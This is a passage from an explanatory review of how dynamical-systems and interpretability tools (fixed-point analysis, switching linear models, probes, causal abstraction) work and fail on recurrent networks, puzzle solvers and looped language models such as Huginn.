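$$J_{\text{motion}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{colour}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

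Under the motion cue, the next update turns the motion pulse into $(2, 0)$ and the colour pulse into $(0, 0)$. Under the colour cue, the results are swapped. Mante and colleagues call the top row of each matrix the selection vector, and its dot product with an input determines how much that input counts. A researcher who looked only at where each pulse first pushed the state could not tell which pulse was relevant.

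The trained network only partly matched the monkeys. The monkeys' motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while the network's did not, and one monkey's colour signals were ambiguous. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) later fitted linear rules directly to the same recordings. One kind of model changed the rule between cues and kept the inputs the same, while the other kept the rule and changed the inputs. Both fitted about equally well. With a language model, a researcher can settle whether the rule or the inputs changed by examining the inputs and calculating the Jacobian from the weights.

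### A line attractor that adds up words

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) examines networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In the main example, a network trained on Yelp reviews, two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the hidden states. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve that lined up with the direction the output layer reads.

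At each of these points, one eigenvalue was very close to 1. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ corresponds to a memory of

$$\tau = \left| \frac{1}{\ln |\lambda|} \right|$$

words, the time in which a displacement shrinks to about 37% of its size. The slowest direction had a memory of about 1,000 words, and the next two had about 100. An average review had about 175 words. By the end of it, the slowest direction would keep about 84% of the first word's effect, compared with 17% for a direction with a memory of 100 words.

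Maheswaranathan and colleagues also calculated how individual words move the state. Positive and negative words pushed it in opposite directions along the curve, while neutral words barely moved it. In effect, the network keeps a running count of positive and negative words. The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of four network types and three collections of reviews.

Counting words accounts for most of the accuracy. On Yelp reviews, a simple classifier that ignores word order reached 93.4%, compared with 95.1% for the main network. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four recurrent networks. But counting words can't explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) examined such effects of context with an artificial task in which "extremely" affected the next word and "not" affected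 the next four. Besides the line attractor, the trained network had directions in which a disturbance faded quickly, corresponding to these short-lived effects.

According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ categories typically stores its evidence on a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a line for two categories or a triangle for three.

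The eigenvalues alone would have shown only that the network stores one number for a long time. To learn that the number measures sentiment, Maheswaranathan and colleagues needed the output layer and words whose tone they knew. To label a line attractor among latent thoughts, researchers would have to relate it to a task variable.

### Where the linear picture fails

A linear rule can be accurate for one step and still fail over many. In the Yelp network, the rule's error was about 10% for one step, but the errors accumulated and made classification much worse. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3% less accurate than the original network, so the problem was the approximation, not linear rules in general.

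Linearisation is also least reliable when an eigenvalue is close to 1, as it is along a line attractor. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that the linear rule gives the right qualitative picture near a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1. For $h \to \tanh(h)$, the slope at 0 is 1, so the state stays where it is under the linear rule, but it actually shrinks slowly towards 0, going from 1 to about 0.12 in 100 steps. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) notes this limitation but says it has not caused major problems in practice.

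*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) is more critical. Researchers often accept slow points, where the state almost stops, as well as exact fixed points, and they choose the cut-off for "slow" subjectively. The paper also argues that linear rules aren't valid around slow points, and that no single linear rule can describe a region with several separate fixed points. Sussillo and Barak had defended slow points by arguing that a trained network needs to hold a memory only for as long as the task lasts. They required the linear term to outweigh both the leftover motion and the curvature, which a researcher with the network's weights can check.

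### Fitting rules to recorded states

Neuroscientists can't calculate a brain's Jacobian, so they fit rules to recordings. Dynamic mode decomposition looks for the matrix $A$ that best predicts each state from the one before:

$$\min_A \sum_t \lVert h_{t+1} - A h_t \rVert^2$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ then describe growth, decay and rotation. But one matrix can badly misrepresent a nonlinear rule. The best linear fit to the first seven steps of $h_{t+1} = \tanh(2h_t)$ from 0.1, together with their mirror image from −0.1, is $h_{t+1} = 1.12\,h_t$. Under this fit the states grow forever, while the real ones settle at ±0.958. A common remedy is to fit a linear rule after adding nonlinear functions of the state, or after stacking several successive states into one longer vector. In theory, a nonlinear system becomes exactly linear with enough such functions, but it may take infinitely many.

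Switching linear systems use several simple rules instead:

$$P(s_{t+1} = j \mid s_t = i) = T_{ij}, \qquad h_{t+1} = A_{s_t} h_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the regime at step $t$, which selects the rule; $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between regimes; and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. For $\tanh(2h)$, one regime could double small values, a second could pull the state towards 0.958, and a third could pull it towards −0.958. The regime would then have to depend on the current value of $h$. Kong and colleagues describe a recurrent version that allows this.

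LFADS (Latent Factor Analysis via Dynamical Systems) fits a recurrent network. An encoder maps a recording to a starting state, and a second network, the generator, runs forward from there to reproduce the activity. The method is useful for noisy recordings of single trials. It offers less benefit for language-model states, which have no measurement noise, and it leaves the researcher with another recurrent network to interpret. Good predictions don't show that the system works like the generator. Kong and colleagues point out that a transformer without recurrence can also recover such dynamics.

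### Comparing how two networks move

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, use fitted rules to compare networks. Their dynamical similarity analysis samples trajectories from both networks, embeds them in a higher-dimensional space and fits a matrix to each, $A_x$ and $A_y$. It then looks for the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the matrices most alike:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C} \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert$$

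Dynamical similarity analysis can score networks with the same dynamics as similar even if their states are arranged differently. It can also separate systems that look alike. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes three systems, one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor, that were given inputs designed to make their average trajectories the same. The method still told them apart when its settings were well chosen. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) notes that the method's result depends on how well its fitted matrices represent the nonlinear systems, and instead aligns the systems' update rules themselves.

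Comparing networks' dynamics without their inputs can miss an important difference. In the two-number version of the dots task, flipping the sign of the second number turns $J_{\text{motion}}$ into $J_{\text{colour}}$, so the distance between them is zero even though one network responds to motion and the other to colour. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) presents a method that separates a system's own dynamics from the effects of its inputs and compares both.

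### Switching states in written reasoning

*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025) also fitted a switching system, using language models that write out their reasoning. It took the hidden state at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 reasoning texts from eight models. One linear rule explained about 51% of the variation in the next state, and a system with four regimes explained about 68% on texts it had not been fitted to. The regimes acted on only 40 directions, which held about half of the total variation, so the remaining directions were not used to tell the regimes apart.

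In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning. They compressed the sentence-end states with CEBRA and fitted a switching system to the result. Their three main measures are the effective number of states, which reflects how many regimes the model uses and how evenly; persistence, which is the share of steps at which the regime stays the same; and transition structure, which is how far the probabilities of moving between regimes are from uniform. The increase in transition structure is the paper's most consistent finding.

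This increase is mostly a consequence of the other two measures. If a model stays in its regime with probability $p$, and no other of the $K$ regimes has a probability above $1/K$, the distance from uniform is exactly $p - 1/K$. Using the reported averages, this formula gives nearly the same values as the paper:

| Model | Effective states $K$ | Persistence $p$ | Reported structure | $p - 1/K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
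| Llama-8B, ordinary | 4.60 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B, reasoning | 4.65 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B, ordinary | 2.60 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, reasoning | 5.30 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B, ordinary | 3.00 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-14B, reasoning | 5.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 5.25 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 5.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

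Reasoning training seems to have added regimes in two of the model pairs and made regimes last longer in the other two. There is little sign that it also changed how the models move between regimes.

CEBRA pulls neighbouring samples together, which could have made the regimes look persistent. To check for this, Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis with non-neighbouring sentences as positive pairs, and the difference between ordinary and reasoning models remained. When they shuffled the sentences, the switching system lost its advantage over a single linear rule, so the order of the steps matters.

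The causal evidence from Harrasse and colleagues varies in strength. Assigning the fitted rules to the wrong steps made predictions worse, but this test changes only the fitted system, not the language model. Nudging an ordinary model's hidden states towards the reasoning model's transitions does intervene on a language model, and it improved performance on hard problems that the ordinary model had consistently failed. Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to abandon unpromising solutions early. This beat a majority vote among complete solutions in 11 of 12 settings and averaged 4.5 points better across all 12. However, the score used to choose which solutions to abandon combined several signals, including which regimes had previously led to wrong answers, so the gain doesn't show how much switching between regimes contributed.

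Every step in these studies has text. Steps end at sentence boundaries, and another language model labelled each sentence with a stage of reasoning so that the researchers could interpret the regimes. Harrasse and colleagues state that they do not extend their claims to reasoning without observable steps.

### A looped model repeats one map

Since attention reads only the current position and earlier ones, a looped model's update for position $i$ is

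$$h^{(i)}_{t+1} = R_i\big(h^{(1)}_t, \dots, h^{(i)}_t,\ e\big)$$

where $t$ counts loops and $e$ is the embedded question, in designs that re-inject it. The state at the last position doesn't determine its own next value. In the bottle problem, two runs could have the same last state after loop 5 but different states where the question gives the number of bottles, and so come apart at loop 6.

Putting all positions together solves this. Let $H_t$ contain every position's state after loop $t$. Then

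$$H_{t+1} = R(H_t, e)$$

with the same $R$ and $e$ at every loop. This is one map that acts repeatedly on one state, as fixed-point analysis requires, provided that the question stays the same and the block receives no loop counter. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, define the state in this way, as one vector with $M \times d$ numbers for $M$ positions of $d$ numbers each. For a question of 50 tokens in Ouro-1.4B, that makes 102,400 numbers.

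The Jacobian of such a state would be enormous, but its structure helps. Because no position depends on later ones, all the blocks above the diagonal are zero:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21} & J_{22} & 0 \\ J_{31} & J_{32} & J_{33} \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix is written here for three positions. Its eigenvalues are those of the diagonal blocks, so once a researcher has found the fixed point for all positions together, they can check stability one position at a time using 2,048-by-2,048 matrices. The blocks below the diagonal also matter in the short run, because a disturbance at an early position can grow at later ones before it dies out.

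Each question has its own fixed points, as each constant input did in the sine-wave network. The 10-bottle and 15-bottle problems define two different maps, so their fixed points don't belong to one shared set of memories. To find out what the fixed points represent, researchers can compare them across many questions, using task variables and the distances between them. Some models may have no fixed points. In small looped models that normalised each layer's input but not the running state, Yang and colleagues found that the state kept growing as the loops continued.

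The map is still valid when a model runs only a few loops, but its fixed points may be less relevant. Starting from 0.1, the one-number example reaches only 0.38 after two updates, less than halfway to the fixed point at 0.958. A model that stops after two passes has to answer from the state it has reached by then, while that state is still moving toward the fixed point. Each token the model writes adds a position to the text and changes the map again.

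### A latent thought is only part of the state

In Coconut and CODI, $z_{t+1} = g\big(F(x, z_1, \dots, z_t)\big)$, so the next thought depends on the question and all the earlier thoughts, which the model reads through its attention cache. If $C_{t-1}$ is the cache before the model processes $z_t$, one complete step is

$$(z_{t+1},\ C_t) = G(z_t,\ C_{t-1})$$

where $C_t$ contains everything in $C_{t-1}$ plus the new keys and values. The full state is the thought together with the cache. In GPT-2, each position adds 18,432 numbers to the cache, 24 times as many as there are in the thought itself.

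Suppose one problem asks about six minutes and another about seven, and in both the fourth thought holds only the new machine's rate, 4 bottles a minute. The fourth thoughts could be identical, but the fifth might hold 24 in the first problem and 28 in the second. No rule that takes only $z_t$ as its input can produce both.

The full state can't have a fixed point because the cache gets longer at every step. Even if two successive thoughts were identical, the next step would read one more cache entry and could give a different result. A researcher could freeze the cache and look for a thought that reproduces itself, but the model never runs this way.

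The cache also complicates derivatives. The first thought affects the third by two routes:

$$\frac{dz_3}{dz_1} = \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial z_2}\,\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1} + \frac{\partial z_3}{\partial z_1}$$

The product is the effect through the second thought, and the last term is the direct effect through the cache. Differentiating the whole run includes both, but multiplying step-to-step Jacobians, as in the formula for Lyapunov exponents, leaves out the direct effect.

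### What six steps can support

Dynamical studies of CODI and Coconut are limited in what they can show because six latent thoughts give only five transitions. In GPT-2, a linear rule for the thoughts has 768 × 768 entries, and one problem constrains it in at most five directions. A thousand problems give 5,000 transitions, but fitting one rule to all of them assumes that the step from the second thought to the third follows the same rule as the step from the fifth to the sixth. That assumption is wrong if thoughts alternate between calculating and storing. Fitting a separate rule to each step avoids the assumption, but each rule applies only once, so its eigenvalues can't predict long-run behaviour.

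The regimes in a switching system may also reflect only the step number, for example if one always covers the odd steps and another the even ones. The fair comparison is a model with one fixed rule for each step. In six thoughts, a two-step cycle could occur at most three times, and it would look the same as fixed roles for odd and even positions.

Long memories are also hard to tell apart. After five steps, a direction with a memory of 100 steps keeps 95% of a disturbance, and one with a memory of 1,000 steps keeps 99.5%. Running the model for 60 thoughts would give more data, but the data would describe a process the model was never trained to carry out.

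With only six steps, researchers can measure how a small change to the second thought affects the sixth, including the effect through the cache. They can also compare the same step across thousands of problems, or replace one thought and trace the effects through to the answer. These methods work even if the hidden state never settles or its update rule changes between steps.

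## How reliable are these tools where the computation is known?

A method can give a convincing but wrong picture of an unfamiliar system. Researchers have therefore tested tools like these on systems whose workings they already know, or whose output they can check against fixed rules.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, treated a computer chip, the MOS 6502, as if it were a brain. They simulated 3,510 of its transistors while it started up the Atari versions of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation gave them the state of every transistor and wire, and engineers already know what each part of the chip does. Jonas and Kording then ran standard neuroscience analyses, counting each time a transistor switched from off to on as a neuron firing.

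| Analysis | Result | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their wiring | Several types, such as transistors that hold stored values | One physical type of transistor |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,560 are essential to all three games, 186 to only one | No transistor is specific to a game |
| Relate switching to the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The strongest examples have no direct role in setting brightness |
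| Correlate the switching of 64 transistors | Pairs are nearly independent, but the whole group is not | Simple interactions between identical parts |
| Average the switching over regions of the chip | Each region has its own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products |
| Test whether one region's past predicts another's future | In Pitfall, the accumulator does not affect the registers | It does affect them |
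| Reduce all activity to six components | Some match the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real |

Most of these results are accurate measurements, but even together they don't reveal the chip's design. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic circuit, and stores the result. Each transistor belongs to a small circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and any program may use that circuit. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is probably part of a circuit that Donkey Kong happened to use before drawing its first frame, when the test stopped.

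The six components had the best chance of success, because Jonas and Kording could compare them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew from the chip's design. Neuroscientists have no such design for a brain. Even so, finding the clock reveals little about what the chip calculates, since everything on the chip is synchronized to it. A principal component that tracks the loop number in a looped model would also be real but reveal little about what the model computes.

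Jonas and Kording argue that their lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Suppose the chip only added pairs of small numbers, and disabling one transistor made 1+1 and 3+1 come out wrong but left 1+2 correct. In binary, only the first two sums carry a digit from the lowest place, so the errors would suggest that the transistor helps with carrying. A researcher can run this kind of experiment on a language model by choosing which problems to give it.

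### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied recurrent networks that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of its rules. Each network has three layers and runs all three layers three times before every move. Each layer's hidden state has 32 numbers for every square of the board.

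Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in these numbers. They labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label was up, down, left, right or never. They got the labels by letting the agent finish the level and recording what it did.

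A linear probe given only one square's 32 hidden-state numbers predicted these labels far better than a probe given the board itself. Adding the eight neighbouring squares helped a lot when the probe read the board, but hardly at all when it read the hidden state, which suggests that the network had already gathered the relevant information at the square. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, giving it 15 extra passes through its layers, the decoded plan came to match its later moves more closely.

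To test whether the agent used the plan, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length.

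| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The control makes the 56% success rate less convincing. Random vectors at the same layer sent the box the long way 31% of the time, so a good part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the short route.

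Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a simpler description of a network with the same design. They inspected all 96 channels (32 at each of three layers) by eye, next to the game, and labelled what each one seemed to show. They classed 59 as path channels, which are active at the squares where a box or the agent will later move in a particular direction. Another 21 had no pattern they could name. Erasing the memory of the path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

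Editing these channels changed the agent's next move more reliably than editing along probe directions. For the agent's own movement, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe edits 20.7%. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference about as large as the uncertainty. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also put weight on channels that only correlate with the plan.

Naming the channels made it possible to read part of the planning procedure from the weights that connect them. Some weights extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. This account led to a successful prediction. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but making the path-extending weights 1.4 times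 as large enabled it to solve a 40×40 level. Many of the same structures also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts.

The network's design made it unusually easy to interpret. It multiplies its hidden state entry by entry, so the state can't be rotated freely as a transformer's can, and a single channel can have a stable meaning. Each position in the state also corresponds to a square on the board, a kind of correspondence that latent thoughts lack.

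### Sudoku, mazes and false solutions

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is closer to a looped language model. It is a small transformer of 27 million parameters that fills in puzzle grids without using language. It keeps two hidden states and updates the low-level state $z_L$ several times for each update of the high-level state $z_H$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L)$$

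Here $x$ is the embedded puzzle. A few such cycles make one step, after which an output layer can turn $z_H$ into a filled-in grid. The model normally stops after at most 16 steps. The puzzle's rules and solution serve as labels, so a researcher can check at every step which cells are right and which break a rule.

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes on both states. At the last step, the probes told whether a Sudoku cell broke the row rule with 88% accuracy. How good that is depends on how many cells break the rule, because a probe that always answered "no" would also score well if few did. Rodrigues and Kang then removed the direction $w$ that each probe used,

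$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w$$

with $w$ scaled to length 1. This changed the model's answers no more than removing a random direction. The probes had found real information in a place the model didn't depend on. The model may still use the same information, however, because a state of 512 numbers can store it along several directions, and this operation deletes only one.

Sparse autoencoders did no better at finding the important parts. Switching off the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.63 points, and switching off 50 random ones lowered it by 3.40. For a version of HRM trained with a more exact method, the drops were 29.64 and 29.63 points. Rodrigues and Kang take this as a sign that the computation is spread across the whole state. Reconstruction error could also explain why the drops are so similar. To switch off a feature, they replace the state with the autoencoder's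 reconstruction of it, and an imperfect reconstruction could cause most of the drop whichever features are missing. Passing the state through the autoencoder with every feature left on would show how much accuracy is lost to reconstruction alone.

Changing a whole state had much larger effects, but on mazes two kinds of change ranked the two states in opposite orders. Setting $z_H$ to zero at every step cut the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, compared with 8.5 for $z_L$. But when the state was replaced with one from a different maze, from the fourth step on, a foreign $z_L$ destroyed 43% to 56% of valid paths, while a foreign $z_H$ did little until the last step. One possible reason is that the model can rebuild a zeroed $z_L$ from $z_H$ and the maze, but follows a wrong path if $z_L$ contains one. Probes detected whether the path was valid about equally well from either state, so they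 did not reveal this difference.

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, followed HRM's hidden state through individual Sudokus. On a single puzzle, the error usually stays level for many steps and then drops to zero almost at once, or never drops. Because the drops come at different steps on different puzzles, the average error falls smoothly, which looks like gradual improvement. Rodrigues and Kang's description of HRM as refining a solution step by step rests largely on averages, so it may not hold for individual puzzles.

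In some failures, the state settles at a fixed point whose grid is wrong. Ren and Liu counted the repeated digits in each row, column and box, and found one such point where the count was low but not zero. Along the straight line from that point to the true solution, the count rises slightly and then falls to zero. They warn that it is premature to say the model is minimising this count. They also mapped the region on a plane through two principal components, which shows only a two-dimensional slice of the full space.

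The model also sometimes failed on easy puzzles. It solved 55% of extremely hard puzzles, but when only one row or even one cell was left to fill, it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. It had trained only on hard puzzles, and adding partly solved ones to the training data removed the problem. With this training change, plus voting over several saved versions of the model and over copies of each puzzle with the digits renamed, accuracy on hard puzzles rose to 96.9%. This gain is consistent with a model that gets trapped and needs fresh starts, but voting also helps many models that don't get trapped.

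### Finished, stuck or still working

The model may still solve a puzzle after giving a wrong answer at step 16. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the Tiny Recursive Model, a smaller successor of HRM, to step 512 on 1,000 hard Sudokus. The version with attention had solved 59.2% by step 16, the usual limit, and 87.5% by step 512. Of the 408 puzzles it had not solved by step 16, it solved 283 later.

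The movement of the hidden state distinguished some of these cases. This movement dropped sharply once the model had solved a puzzle and stayed high on puzzles it never solved. At step 16, though, puzzles the model would solve later looked much like those it would never solve. For 99.3% of the late solutions, the solving step changed the high-level state more than any earlier step did, which agrees with the sudden jumps that Ren and Liu saw in HRM.

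Krishna and colleagues also calculated the Jacobian for single steps. After the model had solved a puzzle, displacements in the direction in which the state was already moving typically shrank to about 0.3 of their size. In the worst direction, they grew about 27 times. The state nevertheless stayed at the solution. A two-number example shows how this can happen:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 27 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

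Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so every displacement eventually dies out. But a displacement of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(27, 0.5)$ after one step, and its length is still about 20 after three steps before falling to about 0.01 after 16. In the attention version of the model, such displacements faded within 16 steps, while in a version without attention they lasted longer. Measuring growth over a single step could therefore make a stable solution look unstable, and a looped model that stops after two passes might produce its answer while a displacement is still near its peak.

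### Networks that solve the same task

A method that reveals how networks solve a task should give similar results for networks that solve it in the same way. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. Two were Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory and sine wave tasks. The third was a version of the dots task in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other. The networks differed in architecture, size, activation function (the nonlinear function applied to each unit), training penalties and random start.

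They reduced each network's states to their main principal components, then compared two networks by finding the linear transformation that made their states correlate best. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on this measure, even though all of them did the task well. In one comparison, a trained network resembled untrained networks more than it resembled another trained network with a different activation function. A high similarity score can therefore come entirely from how two networks are built rather than from what they have learned.

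Fixed points gave more consistent results. For the three-bit task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found each network's fixed points using the search described earlier, then started the state near each one 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting diagrams of which points lead to which were very similar across architectures. The task explains part of this similarity, since a network needs eight separate resting states to hold three bits. The routes between those states are less constrained, so their similarity is more informative.

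The agreement had limits. The comparison required networks to have the same number of fixed points, so the researchers discarded the fewer than 10% that didn't. In the adding task, the simplest networks kept the total along one direction, while more complex architectures spread it over many.

### Important features that hardly show

Many of the methods in the last two sections favour whatever varies most. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, show how misleading this can be with a small network that classifies each input by two features. One feature is easy to learn because it depends linearly on the input, and the other is hard because the dependence is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, and its output layer used both in the same way. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard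 one for about 5%.

An example with two numbers shows why this doesn't affect the network. Let $a$ and $b$ be the easy and hard features, each either 1 or −1, and let the state be $h = (\sqrt{10}\,a,\ b)$. The first number has ten times the variance of the second, but the network can still recover $b$ exactly with reading weights $(0, 1)$. If two inputs differ only in $a$, their states are 6.3 apart. If they also differ in $b$, the distance rises only to 6.6. A principal component analysis that kept one direction would therefore lose $b$, and a matrix of distances would barely reflect it.

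The same thing happened when Lampinen and colleagues compared networks. One that computed both features looked almost the same as one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained only on hard features sometimes looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features of the same inputs. They found two main causes:

- Networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.
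- A nonlinear feature can be built in several ways that no linear transformation turns into one another, so its variance is spread over more directions.

Similar biases appear in transformers, and they mostly affect methods that work without labels. In the small network, a linear probe trained on the hard feature would find it easily, since the output layer already reads that feature linearly, but a researcher would have to think of the label before training the probe.

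Interventions don't fully solve the problem either. Researchers usually use the same biased tools to choose what to intervene on, so they may confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features leave unexplained. Even this could fail in principle, because a system can use information in a form designed to be unreadable. Homomorphic encryption, for example, lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. The method is generally too slow for practical use, which gives some reason to expect trained networks to use simpler formats.

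### Several explanations for one network

An explanation can also pass every test and still not be the only one that does. A popular standard, called causal abstraction, starts from a proposed algorithm with named variables. For the bottle problem, one variable could be the new machine's rate. The researcher looks for a reversible map $\phi$ that splits the hidden state into a part $v$ for that variable and a remainder $u$. They then replace $v$ with its value from another problem and convert the result back:

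$$(v, u) = \phi(h), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(v_{\text{other}},\ u)$$

If the other problem has 15 bottles, the algorithm's rate becomes 6 and its answer becomes 36. The explanation succeeds on this test if the network also answers 36.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if $\phi$ can be any function, every network fits every algorithm. The proof assumes, roughly, that different inputs give different hidden states and that the hidden states can produce every possible output. $\phi$ can then perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can identify the problem from the hidden state, calculate the rate itself, and return a hidden state that leads to the predicted answer.

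This also happened in practice when Sutter and colleagues used flexible maps and reached 100% success on language models with random weights. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, which these models can't do. Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps avoids the problem, and a linear map can still undo an arbitrary rotation of the hidden states. But this restriction assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which may be false for some of them. As training progressed, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score, so a simple map that works on the trained model but not on an untrained copy is better evidence than a high score alone.

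Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same lack of uniqueness. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, one circuit allowed several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the same network. These networks were tiny, but larger ones have more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria.

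More varied interventions can also rule out some candidates. For the bottle problem, one procedure stores the new machine's rate, 4 bottles per minute, and multiplies it by six minutes. Another stores twice the number of bottles, 20, then multiplies by six and divides by the 5 it reads from the question. Both answer 24. Patching in the stored value from the 15-bottle problem doesn't distinguish them, because both then answer 36 (6×6 and 30×6÷5). Patching from a problem in which the old machine fills 10 bottles in 10 minutes does distinguish them, because the first procedure then answers 2×6=12 and the second still answers 20×6÷5=24.

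## What have the tools found in looped language models?

Findings about language models are harder to check than findings about a microprocessor or Sudoku, because there is no blueprint or rulebook to compare them with. Most studies of looped language models have recorded how the hidden state moves from loop to loop. On most tokens it settles, at least in designs that re-inject the question, and on a few it circles or drifts. Recordings can't show whether this motion helps the model reason. The most direct test so far removes an oscillation and lets the loop continue, but it used puzzle solvers instead of language models.

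### Three kinds of path in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 loops on a few example texts and measured how far each token's earlier states were from its last state, which they took as an approximate end point. Key parts of the question and the start of the model's reply took longer to settle than other tokens, and three identical dots in one text settled in different ways. At the token "school", the distance rose and fell instead of shrinking steadily.

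Geiping and colleagues also applied PCA to all the states in a text and plotted each token's path on the first six components, two at a time. Many tokens moved to a fixed point. Others orbited, including the "3" in a question that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", and words such as "makes" and "thinks" that shape the reply. The token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, a pattern they call a slider.

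The same patterns appeared from different random starting states, so they don't come from the starting noise. Their purpose is less clear, but Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could work like the periodic patterns in small transformers trained on arithmetic, and that the model could use sliders to count loops. This evidence is observational, because they didn't alter any path to see whether the answer changed.

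### Orbits are rare

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, counted how often Huginn's state fails to settle. For every token in the GSM8k test problems, they compared the state after each loop with the state after loop 128. The result depended on the instructions placed before the problem:

| Text before the problem | Tokens that did not settle | Problems with at least one such token |
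|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | 0.76% |
| Short instruction about mathematics | 0.01% | 0.45% |
| Long description of a thoughtful assistant | 0.14% | 2.81% |
| Padding of the same length | 0.05% | 0.83% |

Geiping and colleagues had plotted orbits using the long description, so their plots show unusual behaviour under the instructions most likely to produce it. The padding had a smaller effect, which suggests that the description's content matters as well as its length.

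The percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. Their rule counts a token as settled if at least 90% of its states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last one, an angle of up to 18 degrees. An orbit smaller than that would count as a fixed point, so the table shows only how rare large orbits are.

### A cycle within each loop

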